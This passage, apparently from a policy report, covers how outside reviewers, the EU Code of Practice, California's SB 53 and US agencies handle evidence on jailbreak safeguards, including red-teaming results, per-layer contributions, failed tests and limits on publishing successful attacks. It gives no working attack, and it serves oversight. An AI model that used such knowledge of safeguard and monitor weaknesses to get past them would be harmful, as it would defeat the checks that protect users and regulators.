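Reporting has changed less. Anthropic's account of the joint testing omits how much the repairs helped, which Feffer and colleagues had already complained about. Testing may also still be too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most AI red-teaming looks for technical flaws in models and neglects the wider systems around them. The choice of attacks can also make a monitor look more reliable than it is, as UK AISI described in a case study published in November 2026.

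### What an outside reviewer should ask for

Feffer and colleagues drew up questions to ask before, during and after a red-teaming exercise. The following list adapts the idea to layered safeguards.

| Evidence to request | What the answer should include |
|---|---|
| The claim and the decision | The attacker, the harm, the acceptable risk and the decision that the evidence supports |
| Residual of the whole stack | Attack success rate with a confidence interval, for the system that customers use |
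| Attack families and budget | Results for each family, with the attackers' time, money, tries, feedback and knowledge |
| Results with and without each layer | Marginal contributions, including with other layers switched off, and false refusals |
| Failed tests | Every test the safeguards failed, every test the developer stopped early, and what changed afterwards |
| Changes since testing | New model versions, thresholds, tools, customers and published jailbreaks |
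| Funding and control | Who paid, who chose the tests, and who could stop publication |

The reviewer needs the failed tests because a developer can make a poor safeguard look perfect by publishing only its best result. If attacks succeed 10% of the time and the developer runs five separate tests of 20 attempts each, there is a 48% chance that at least one test will have no successful attacks. The reviewer should therefore ask for a list of planned tests, written before any of them began.

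A test can be useful evidence even if the developer paid for it, and few other organizations could afford the work. The terms of the test matter more than who paid. Clymer and colleagues suggest that red-teamers should receive large rewards for getting past the safeguards and should own no shares in the company. A reviewer should be more skeptical if the developer also chose the attacks, graded the answers and decided what to publish.

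If the developer can't provide all the evidence, the residual of the whole stack matters most in deciding whether to release a model. Results with and without each layer matter more when the developer wants credit for a particular safeguard or plans to remove one. The reviewer should treat a layer without those results as untested, even if it scores extremely well on its own.

### What the EU requires

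The EU's AI Act classes some of the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do so. Developers may choose another way to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, took effect on August 2, 2026.

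A developer that signs the code agrees to make its safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. It must assess whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. It may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin in case the safeguards fail.

The developer reports its results to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and describe the conditions under which the argument for release would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the developer generally has to update the report every six months, or sooner if something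 seriously undermines that argument.

Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. It can also skip this if an early search finds no qualified evaluator, but then it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

The required comparison shows roughly how much the safeguards add as a group, but not how much each one adds, so a useless layer could go unnoticed in an effective stack. The code comes closest to requiring evidence of each layer's marginal contribution in its provision that testing should be more thorough when the decision depends on "specific mitigations". The AI Office could reasonably use that wording to request results with and without a layer, but the code doesn't explicitly require them.

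### What California and the US government require

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies more on public disclosure. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before release and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness.

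When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by knowingly presenting a useless layer as strong protection, but might not if it sincerely believed the results of an inadequate test.

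SB 53 doesn't require companies to report each safeguard's marginal contribution, and it doesn't specify how effective safeguards must be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does almost nothing about the risks the law covers. Publishing such a policy would be embarrassing, though, which gives companies some reason to do more. The final law is also weaker than earlier proposals, which would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. An analysis for the California State Assembly also lists a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

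SB 53 is stricter in one respect than Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic gives little weight to a jailbreak if weaker AI models can provide the same help. SB 53 excludes information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company can't use that exclusion just because a competitor's AI gives the same answer.

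US federal testing has relied heavily on cooperation. Anthropic describes its work with CAISI as voluntary. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance, issued for a second round of public comment, and does not require developers to test safeguards or measure what each one adds. The government can still act forcefully, as it did in its order against Fable 5, but Anthropic says the order gave no details that other developers could use as a testing standard.

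### Secrecy and publication

Publishing all the evidence would help attackers. A table of results with and without each layer would show them which safeguard matters most and which ones they can ignore. Records of failed tests are even more sensitive if they include the prompts that got past the safeguards.

Secrecy protects weak safeguards from criticism as well as from attack. Feffer and colleagues argue that people who rely on a model need to know which harms the testers investigated and which they left out. They also think companies could publish the cost of red-teaming with little risk. Knowing the cost would help outsiders judge how hard the testers tried.

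Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's reports to regulators. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Companies also send a state agency confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. In the EU, the AI Office normally receives the full report, and the code calls for companies to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

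A reasonable division is to publish the residual, the attackers' budget, the false refusal rate, the number of failed tests and the names of the testers. Regulators and independent reviewers should also see the results for each layer and the successful attacks. Attackers would learn little from the public figures, but customers and competitors could use them to challenge a claim that looked too good.

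Confidential review works only if the reviewers can object publicly. Under the EU code, companies must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. That gives a developer about six weeks to fix a weakness before the public learns of it. Companies can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.
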